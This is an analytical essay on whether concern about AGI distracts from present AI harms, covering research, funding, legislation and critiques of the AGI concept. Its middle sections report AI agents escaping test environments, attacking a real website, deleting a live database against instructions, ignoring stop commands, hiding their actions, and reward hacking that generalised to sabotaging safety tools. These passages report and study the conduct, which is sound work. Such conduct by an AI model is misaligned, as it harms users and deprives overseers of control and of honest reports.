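Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a linguist, argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company research on existential risk misdirects regulators towards imaginary scenarios while AI contributes to wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by management software. Both pieces belong to the debate of 2023 and early 2024, and parts are now out of date. Hanna and Bender compared language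 models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" with no ability to reason, which is a poor description of systems that now help to improve mathematical results. Their point about harm still holds, because a biased tenant-screening program does the same damage whether or not other programs can reason.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, made a more careful case in September 2025. Its paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) accepts that AI poses long-term risks but objects to AGI as the sole focus. It argues that long-term and present concerns might compete because, once a calculation includes all future generations, no present harm can match even a small chance of extinction. It concludes that such a framework is "designed to override the other".

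That describes some philosophers and donors well, but the case for precaution does not depend on counting future generations, and few legislators set their priorities that way. Loi and colleagues also link this way of thinking to the Trump administration. The link is odd, because only weeks earlier one of the administration's advisers had called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, in nearly the same words as the critics.

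Excitement about AGI may cause present harms as well as distract from them. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, a University of Michigan brief for public service organisations, argues that companies often describe what their products may do one day as if they could do it now, and that a belief that AGI is close makes such claims easier to accept. An agency may then buy a tool that does not work. Coyne lists hiring, lending, criminal justice, child welfare and health insurance among the fields where predictive tools have produced discriminatory or mistaken results.

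These critics are concerned about harms such as biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and chatbots that manipulate their users. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is among the best documented cases. The Dutch tax authority used software to score benefit applications for fraud risk, and the software treated applicants without Dutch nationality as more suspicious. Officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that were often large enough to ruin a family. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The case shows how much damage fairly simple software can do when governments use it. It also shows that officials can ignore such damage for years without being distracted by AGI, which hardly any politician was discussing at the time.

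### Public attention

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this version directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants from the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 from the United States.

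Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines to match the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

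The table shows the effect of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests.

| What participants rated | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
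| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

If existential headlines crowded out concern about present harms, the figures in the last three rows should be negative. The only negative figure is a drop of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

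This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening article makes readers dismiss deepfakes. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of months of such articles, because participants gave their ratings right after reading five headlines. Participants could also give both kinds of harm a ten, so they didn't have to choose between them as an editor does with a front page or a committee does with a limited number of hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

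The news media do not seem to have given existential risk much coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6%, legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations and discrimination in 32.9%, and environmental harm in 1.86%.

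A language model sorted the articles and made a fair number of mistakes, and the researchers could not retrieve most of the articles they had found, often because of paywalls. Even so, sorting errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 7% and 51%. A bigger limitation is that the sample ends almost two years before the alarm of September 2026. A survey that followed the same people through that month and made them choose which problem Congress should take up first would be a much harder test of the claim than the 2024 experiments.

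### Research money

AlgorithmWatch argues that alignment research absorbs money that could go to more immediate problems, such as chatbots that manipulate people's emotions. Its most concrete evidence about funding is that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had directed $336 million to AI safety research.

Open Philanthropy's $336 million shows that AI safety is well funded, but not who would otherwise have received the money. The organization also funded malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so without its concern about AGI, it might have spent the money on mosquito nets rather than on research into biased hiring software.

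The grants that critics of AGI talk received in 2023 are also evidence against crowding out. In August, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, up from a 2021 grant of $1 million over three years. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, got $1.33 million over three years, compared with an earlier grant of $570,000 over five. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But foundations often take a year or more to change direction, so a slow shift could not have shown up in the 2023 grants.

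Researchers may be scarcer than money. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that young academics choose superintelligence over present harms because of the funding and prestige. A donor who brings new money to superintelligence research takes none from the Algorithmic Justice League, but can still hire a doctoral student the League wanted. Settling whether AGI draws researchers away from present harms would require following the same funders and researchers over several years, and examining the applications the funders rejected as well as those they approved. A fall in grants for present harms just as a funder took up AGI would support the claim, particularly if the same programme officers had made both decisions.

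### Seats at the table

Concern about AGI could plausibly crowd out present harms at summits and on expert panels, where seats are limited. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with matters such as misuse and loss of control, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British organisers told critics that other international bodies were already working on present harms. Most members of the UN's scientific panel, by contrast, care more about present harms.

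Many of the witnesses at US Senate hearings on AI have come from AI companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Altman proposed a licensing agency. By one of Leach's counts, ten of sixteen participants came from industry, though 21 people testified in all.

The companies did talk about distant possibilities, but Leach finds that promised benefits played a large part in pushing present harms aside. Altman hoped that AI would one day help cure cancer, while admitting that current systems could not. Senators tended to repeat such hopes without the qualification. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, also presented AGI as a benefit, estimating its value to be at least $14 quadrillion. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought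 superhuman AI might be a couple of years away but said a pause was not going to happen. Two of the six hearings did address present harms, covering journalism and election deepfakes.

State AI committees are a useful comparison because they hardly discussed AGI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination came up in 61% of the reports and loss of privacy in 44%. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48% of the research literature the study used for comparison.

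Removing AGI from the agenda would probably not do much for the people DAIR wanted to hear from, since industry can evidently supply most of a committee's outside participants even when AGI isn't mentioned. Of the 35 who spoke to New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The committees' reports also discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks.

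AlgorithmWatch points to congressional staffing as a subtler way that concern about AGI could crowd out present harms. A fellowship programme funded by Open Philanthropy placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's forums on AI. This shows that people concerned about AGI had access to an important office, but not that anyone else lost access. Committee staff could supply that evidence by saying whom they considered inviting to the forums and why they chose someone else.

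### Legislative time

O'Sullivan makes the strongest recent case that concern about AGI crowds out present harms in legislation, arguing that political energy in the United States, Britain and the EU "clusters around future, speculative systems". The laws themselves have a rather different focus. The next table sorts the main measures that the EU, the US government and several American states adopted between 2024 and 2026.

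| Measure | What it does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive on violence against women, May 2024 | Requires member states to criminalise the sharing of sexual deepfakes without consent | Present harms |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | Targets discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending | Present harms |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | Bans some uses, regulates others such as hiring, and sets duties for the most capable models | Both |
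| Illinois employment law, August 2024 | Bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate | Present harms |
| EU platform work directive, October 2024 | Requires a human to decide whether to suspend a driver's or courier's account | Present harms |
| EU product liability directive, October 2024 | Makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable for damage | Both |
| US Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Criminalises publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them | Present harms |
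| California frontier AI law, September 2025 | Makes the largest developers publish safety plans | Frontier risks |
| California companion chatbot law, October 2025 | Requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Present harms |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2025 | Among much else, orders the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for advanced AI, including AGI | Frontier risks |
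| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 | Requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents | Frontier risks |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Sets up voluntary sharing of models with the government before release | Frontier risks |

Six of the twelve measures mainly concern present harms, four concern frontier risks and two cover both. A complete list would probably have a larger share on present harms, because the states had enacted more than 131 AI-related laws by 2024 and very few laws anywhere deal with frontier models. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs the "distraction argument" premise by premise and finds it largely unsupported. It similarly cites the deepfake bills that California's governor signed in 2024.

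Counting laws cannot answer O'Sullivan's argument, because a law can name a present harm and do little about it. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and discrimination but placed its strongest requirements on developers of very large models. Judged by its penalties, though, the EU's AI Act gives priority to present harms. Its highest fines, up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, are for banned uses such as social scoring, while fines for developers of general-purpose models are capped at 3%.

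The Act's timetable gives critics another ground for complaint. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the planned start of the rules for uses such as hiring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the hiring rules by up to 16 months. It had also decided to withdraw a proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The Commission said that technical standards for the hiring rules were not ready and that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal about lawsuits. It did not cite AGI as a reason for either decision. Concern about the cost of regulation to European companies seems a more likely cause than concern about superintelligence.

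*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest American count of how often policy documents cover each AI risk. It used a language model to record the risks covered in 684 proposed and enacted federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. AI pursuing its own goals appeared in 38 documents, discrimination in 87 and loss of privacy in 184. Detailed measures, which critics might take more seriously than mentions, were also more common for discrimination, with 37 documents describing them, compared with ten for AI pursuing its own goals.

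Frontier risks get more attention if they include AI with dangerous capabilities, which 123 documents mention. Some of the harms that worry DAIR most get very little. Inequality and worse jobs appear in 36 documents, and environmental damage in 38. AI pursuing its own goals gets about as little attention, so it seems unlikely to have crowded out those harms.

Like the table, these counts do not show what lawmakers would have done if nobody had mentioned AGI. The Dutch case and the defeat of many ordinary technology bills suggest that they might have done nothing. The counts also stop before the autumn of 2026, when Congress had a superintelligence ban, a shutdown bill and proposals for a new regulator to consider at the same time. Concern about AGI is more likely to crowd out other AI legislation in Washington now than it was in 2024.

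Research on the link between stories about AI and government priorities could in principle help show whether concern about AGI crowds out present harms. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared three texts: one by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless governments stop it; the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technology; and DAIR's research philosophy. They argue that each text treats the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its author's remedy, and that such thinking narrows the choices governments consider.

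Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for traces of these stories in policy and find a mixture. They associate the EU's AI Act with the critics of present harms, and the Trump administration's policy with Andreessen's camp. They see a British institute that O'Sullivan regards as devoted to extreme and hypothetical risks as also working on bias and everyday misuse. But they say they do not know how the stories reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out, so their study can't show that one story displaced another.

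Two kinds of research would give better evidence of whether concern about AGI crowds out present harms. One would use collections like the one Hung and colleagues analysed to check whether bills on discrimination or surveillance became rarer or less detailed after the spring of 2023, and again after September 2026. The other would ask the staff who schedule hearings and draft bills what they dropped to make room for AGI. A clear case of crowding out would be a committee that cancelled debate on a bill it had prepared on hiring software and spent the week on superintelligence instead.

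### Where the two camps need each other

Supporters of action on AGI often reply that many measures address both AGI risks and present harms. A duty to report serious incidents would cover agents that break out of a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, and chatbots that encourage users to kill someone, as one called Sarai did with Jaswant Singh Chail, who planned to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. Protection for whistleblowers would similarly help with both. If companies disclosed how they build their models, as DAIR demanded in 2023, it would be easier to check for both bias and dangerous abilities.

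The reply fails for some of the most prominent measures. A pause on models trained with more than 10^25 operations would not have affected the Dutch tax authority's software, which needed a tiny fraction of that computing power. A rule on couriers' accounts would not stop anyone from building a superintelligence. A bill meant to address both problems would need a clause that would have helped the Dutch parents.

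Present harms may also make a later catastrophe more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could worsen other threats to humanity's survival. Loi and colleagues describe a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe. If that is right, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to fight disinformation and surveillance. Neither work measures how strong the link is, so a donor can't use them to decide how to divide a budget.

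Campaigners against AGI also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, argued that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Its claim about extinction warnings may already be out of date after the events of September 2026, but a campaign that needs voters would still be unwise to ignore their existing worries.

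The two camps also share opponents. In his manifesto, Andreessen attacks people who worry about extinction and people who worry about ethics as enemies of progress. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, he ended both its civil rights provisions and its duties for developers of large models. Migineishvili and colleagues recount that the Trump administration later backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. The moratorium would have put states that kept their own AI rules at risk of losing federal money. That would have put pressure on Colorado over its discrimination law, and on California and New York over the frontier laws they passed later that year.

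A better-designed offer might divide people worried about AGI from people worried about present harms. Suppose Congress proposed strict federal rules for frontier models in exchange for overriding all state AI laws. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2027 might reasonably accept, and a job applicant in Colorado would then lose a legal protection because of other people's concern about AGI.

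## The charge that AGI is a confused idea that serves its builders

Some critics think governments should not be debating AGI at all, because the idea is confused and mainly benefits the companies that promote it. These are separate arguments, and either could be right without the other. For example, James Watt popularised horsepower in the 1780s to help sell steam engines to people who used horses. The unit helped his business, but it was also a clear measure that carmakers still use. Chemists of the same period explained fire by phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, but nobody made a fortune by promoting the idea.

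### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues that the concept is unsound in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance*, which the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published in December 2025. He had already made the core of the argument in a white paper in May 2024, which the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) summarises. Mueller thinks that predictions of an AGI catastrophe depend on three fallacies:

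- *Unlimited generality* is the belief that a machine could have an all-purpose intelligence like a person's, only without limits.
- *Anthropomorphism* is the belief that machines have human goals and desires, including a wish to survive.
- *Omnipotence* is the belief that a machine that calculates better than people would therefore have power over them.

The first objection is strong against the broadest definitions, such as the USCC's, because nobody can list "every task". But few policy arguments depend on a definition that broad. A system that could write software, break into networks and imitate a manager's voice on the phone would worry a bank even if it could do nothing else.

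The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the second objection. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), METR's investigators concluded that the break-in was reconnaissance, part of a much larger effort to work out how a benchmark's grader would judge the agents. Such an effort doesn't require a wish to survive or to rule anyone.

But a machine can do damage without human motives. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets over and over. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players. Scientific American quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who traces the behaviour of today's agents to this older problem, and points out that agents "need no independent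 agenda to cause damage".

Mueller's third objection, that intelligence alone does not give a machine control of a power station, resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the catalogue of 44 cases, partly supports him. METR judged some of the incidents almost as serious as setting up a small rogue deployment, meaning agents that run without permission. But it thought that sustaining such a deployment against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond the abilities it had observed.

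That finding applies to the models of early 2026, and METR could reach a different one about later models. Whether a system could gain power over people is therefore a factual question that evaluators have to reassess for each new model, but calling the belief a fallacy suggests that logic alone can settle it.

Mueller concludes that governments should regulate particular uses of AI rather than "AI" itself. For example, a medicines regulator would judge a program that reads X-rays, and a financial regulator one that trades shares. Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* similarly treats the July incident as a problem for internet governance. On that view, the important questions are how agents should prove their identity, who may give them permissions, and how investigators can trace an attack that crosses several countries in seconds.

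The incident also poses a problem for Mueller's conclusion. OpenAI was testing the agents, not using them in a hospital or a bank, so hospital and bank regulators would have had no reason to examine them until they attacked somebody.

### Misbehaviour in ordinary use

Mueller supported his case by writing that this kind of misbehaviour had not appeared in production systems, the ones people use for real work. Some incidents contradict him. Five months before his article appeared, for example, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. The best-known incidents of summer 2026 do not contradict him, because they happened in tests and the companies had switched off their usual safeguards.

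Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 18 come from METR's own tests and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's, and METR believes that most of these happened during real use. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent went beyond its task and tried to hide what it had done. In five, it might have fooled a user who took a second look.

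*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for such cases among ordinary users. It defines *scheming* as the covert pursuit of aims that a system's developers or users did not intend. The paper partly agrees with sceptics like Mueller about the well-known weaknesses of laboratory evidence of scheming. Some experiments use toy settings or encourage a model to play an evil AI, and some show only that a model *can* deceive people, not that it tends to. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

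To get around these problems, the researchers collected more than 183,000 conversations that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026 and scored them with software. They found 698 incidents. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject does not seem to explain the whole increase.

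The count is rough. It includes behaviour only related to scheming, such as an agent openly disobeying its user. People can fake a screenshot, though not a link to a conversation on a company's own site. The researchers also could not say how many tasks agents had completed without trouble. If five times as many people were using agents by March, incidents could have risen fivefold without any agent becoming less reliable. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

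*Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) describes an AI agent that published an article attacking a software engineer after he rejected code it had submitted to his project. A week later, an agent belonging to a safety director at Meta deleted her emails in bulk and ignored repeated commands to stop. Krueger runs a campaign group, Evitable, and has a strong incentive to pick alarming examples, but both incidents happened outside a laboratory.

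Mueller's factual claim was therefore doubtful when he published it and is wrong now. The harm in ordinary use, such as lost files and a damaged reputation, has so far been no greater than he would expect from faulty software.

### Correction by trial and error

Mueller also argued that developers can correct misaligned systems by trial and error, as engineers do with other machines. Replit, for example, changed its agent after the outcry over the deleted database. After finding misbehaviour in its own tests, Anthropic built a program that recognises when a model is trying to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect and alerts a person, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

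The history of that correction is less encouraging. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's model Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The earliest incident was in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't begin reviewing the transcripts until 23 July, at least twelve weeks later. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day.

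METR found that none of the agents in its catalogue had effectively disabled a monitor or erased the record of its actions, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But agents often run without such monitoring. Scientific American reports that when Britain's AI Security Institute tested agents that had deliberately been given internet access, it had no purpose-built system for watching them in real time. Some of the agents went beyond their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended. METR also could not rule out that companies had missed, or not disclosed, much more severe incidents.

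Delays in finding faults matter more as models improve faster. Suppose a company takes three months to discover a fault and starts using a new model every two months. By the time it finds the fault, it has already replaced the model, and the replacement may be more capable and have the same fault.

Mueller also argued that nobody knew of a process that would amplify a small misalignment into a large one. A month before his article appeared, Anthropic's researchers had published a candidate. They let an experimental model learn to cheat on real coding tasks. The model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so, according to International Business Times UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. The researchers mostly prevented these other behaviours by telling the model during training that cheating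 was allowed, though it still cheated.

That result supports Mueller on correction but counts against him on amplification. Trial and error has worked on faults that people noticed and that did limited damage. People have not yet had to use it on a fault that was well hidden or that destroyed something irreplaceable, and those are the cases that worry people who fear AGI.

### Six traps, and whether they apply to policy

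In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, presented at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) criticise the concept from inside the field. They argue that aiming for AGI leads researchers to choose worse goals because it aggravates six existing problems, which they call traps. They do not claim that AGI is impossible.

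| Trap | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same word and wrongly assume that they want the same thing |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts and badly designed experiments make weak research weaker |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People treat a goal as purely technical when it involves political or ethical choices |
| Goal lottery | Money, circumstances or luck decide which goals researchers pursue |
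| Generality debt | People use the flexibility of a tool as a reason to put off hard decisions |
| Normalised exclusion | The people affected, and experts from other fields, have no say in the goals |

The paper is advice to researchers on what to aim for, so it does not automatically apply to governments. A legislator can prepare for AGI without wanting it, as a city prepares for a flood. The traps therefore apply most directly to policies that adopt AGI as a goal, such as the USCC's Manhattan Project, and less directly to a bill that would restrict it. But people who want to restrict AGI also have to agree on what words mean, make choices about values and decide what can wait, so three of the traps can apply to them too. Salvaggio, a co-author of the paper, applied all six to policy in his March 2025 article, while stressing that he spoke only for himself.

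Salvaggio's example of the *illusion of consensus* is a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI. They began with a system that could do "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer" and settled on "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs". Salvaggio points out that pocket calculators already fit the second description. Two ministers could vote for the same AGI budget while one expects a machine that outperforms the whole civil service and the other expects better accounting software.

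A housing department could *presume value-neutrality* if it asked an AI system to divide 100 flats among 1,000 families. The system might accurately predict which families would fall ill or lose their jobs without a flat. But its predictions could not settle whether a nurse who works nearby should come before a family that has waited nine years, because residents disagree about what is fair. Salvaggio worries that talk of AGI turns political questions like this one into technical ones, and that people ask how to build a machine clever enough to distribute resources instead of how to agree on the distribution.

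Salvaggio's example of *generality debt* is the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of large technology companies, says Eric Schmidt has relied on that hope. He dismissed concern about AI's harm to the climate by saying people are not set up to coordinate on climate change.

Waiting for a better tool can sometimes be sensible, but someone has to calculate whether the expected savings exceed the cost of the delay. Officials who say only that AGI will transform engineering have not done this. Suppose a town needs a $100 million flood barrier and loses $10 million to floods every year without one. Officials hope that in three years an AI system will design a barrier for half the price. Waiting would cost $30 million in flood damage for a possible saving of $50 million, so it makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60%.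 If the system takes five years, the damage would equal the saving, and the town could not gain even if success were certain.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the objection that researchers should keep AGI as a goal and define it better. They accept that careful work such as the *Levels of AGI* proposal avoids some of the traps, and they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids more. They still want researchers to drop the goal, mainly because a single unifying goal leaves less room for many specific ones and because the word "intelligence" encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. The concern about hype is more relevant to legislators than the first reason, which has little force for them because they are not trying to unify a field. A member of Congress who votes on a superintelligence bill may be responding to the word in its title rather than the definition in its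 text.

### Who gains from talk of AGI

The charge that the idea of AGI serves its builders does not depend on whether the concept is sound. In 2025 the AI Now Institute's researchers called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use it to override any objection about cost, energy or present harm. They described three ways this helps the companies that build AI.

First, AGI seems inevitable. If one company does not build it, another will, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Bessent made the same argument about countries when he said that China won't pause. But the excuse has not stopped Europe and several American states from passing AI laws since 2024.

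Second, the promise of AGI keeps investment coming. The companies need enormous sums for chips and data centres, and each new model makes the next one look worth paying for. AI Now compares this with the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars because it hoped for new military abilities and feared that Japan would get ahead. According to AI Now, the programme failed to meet even its own goals.

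Third, the idea of AGI displaces other experts. If a machine will soon understand everything, the people who build it appear qualified to speak about hospitals and schools, while nurses and teachers do not. AI Now cites a paper in *Nature* that reported an automated laboratory had made more than 40 new materials. Two materials chemists then found systematic errors in the work. This harm is real, but AGI is only one cause. For example, most speakers at New Jersey's AI committee came from industry, though the committee's report did not discuss AGI.

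Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains how such a promise can last. Ordinary hype is short-lived because a company promises a product by a certain date, and customers then find out whether it works. *Deep hype* is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, which makes it "nearly impossible to verify in the present".

Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. Each lets investors imagine what they like. A company that says it is developing a new insulin has to show that it works, but one that says it is developing AGI can appeal to people who hope for new medicines,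 cheap labour or military power. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, then the largest funding round for a private technology company.

The theory fits early 2025 better than late 2026. Some company leaders did give dates, and observers have since found several of their predictions wrong and others only months late. The companies also have more to show investors than a promise. Anthropic had two profitable quarters in a row this year, according to Karpf, although it earned that money by selling present models, not AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves also relies on industry leaders' public statements, which cannot show why investors invested. A better test would be whether companies that talk about AGI raise more money than companies with similar products that don't.

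A more serious problem is that both accounts treat warnings as promotion. Belsunces Gonçalves counts predictions of extinction as part of the hype, and AI Now argues that they make AI look all-powerful and encourage an arms race. That may well be true of some warnings. But if calling AGI wonderful and calling it deadly both count as marketing, nothing a company says could count against the theory. The theory is easier to test against what companies do, especially when those actions cost them money.

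### When company leaders asked to slow down

The leaders' September 2026 calls for slower progress provided such a test, but words alone required little sacrifice. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Elon Musk's whole response to Amodei's essay was "Dario is right". Altman announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because, with so much happening on safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". But OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

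Amodei risked more, because he published his essay when Anthropic was believed to be about to sell shares. The Hindustan Times article suggested that its banks might have to lower the price or postpone the sale. Anthropic then delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's argument that the delay is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. A company that cared only about looking powerful would have little reason to accept such a delay.

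Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the manifestos of technology executives, responded in September. He believes that Amodei means what he says, but objected that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares and expected to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", Karpf wrote, and Anthropic did go public in November. Karpf thinks that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise any that got in the company's way. He concludes that such a company should not set the pace for everyone else.

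Whether a rule favours the leader depends on its details. Suppose outside testing costs every developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion but half the revenue of one that earns $100 million, so the requirement would protect large companies from small ones. A waiting period can do the opposite. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and if a law imposed the same rule on everyone, a company in second place could catch up without waiting. Lotz reports that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, which a company seeking one weak national rule would be unlikely to request.

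Karpf is more convincing about the embedded evaluators. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it. Without such a requirement, Karpf expects AI evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, and may hesitate to write a damning report about a future employer.

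Karpf overstates Amodei's faith in self-regulation, since Amodei also called for governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies in the same essay. But such a law alone would not close the gap in pay.

### From motive to evidence

When a company profits from a claim, that is a reason to check the evidence instead of taking the company's word. It doesn't make the claim false, just as an umbrella seller's interest in predicting rain doesn't make rain less likely. People who point out that a company profits from a claim often write as if that disproved it.

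Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI models will be dangerous. Suppose also that an AI company warns that they will be, but it gains from sounding powerful and would give this warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger was real. The warning is not evidence either way, so the senator's estimate should stay at 20%. Lowering it to 5% would make sense only if the company were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger.

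A costly act can give the senator evidence that a danger is real. If the company would delay a model 40% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, a delay should raise the senator's estimate of the chance of danger from 20% to 50%. If the company would delay 30% of the time without any danger, for example because its chips were late, the estimate should rise only to 25%. Much of the dispute over Anthropic's six-week delay is about which case it resembles.

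Commercial interest also does not explain every warning about AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Other people profit from the message that AI is safe, including Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies. Since there are financial interests on both sides, they cannot settle which side is right.

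A company's motives matter more when it proposes a policy than when it reports a danger. Researchers can test whether agents break out of their environments, no matter who first made the claim. But a proposal for a licence or a speed limit also divides money and power between companies, and the company that drafted it will have thought about its own share. A government can therefore accept a company's evidence of danger and still reject the policy it proposes, which is close to what Karpf recommends.

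A company's motive is also a reason to ask it for disclosure. Before selling shares, a company has to tell investors about the risks it faces. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, told Hindustan Times that once the regulator has approved these disclosures, they limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. A company therefore has a selfish reason to include a general warning about dangerous AI, so the warning is weak evidence for or against the danger. Specific facts would be more useful, such as how many times the company's agents broke out of a test and how long it took anyone to notice.

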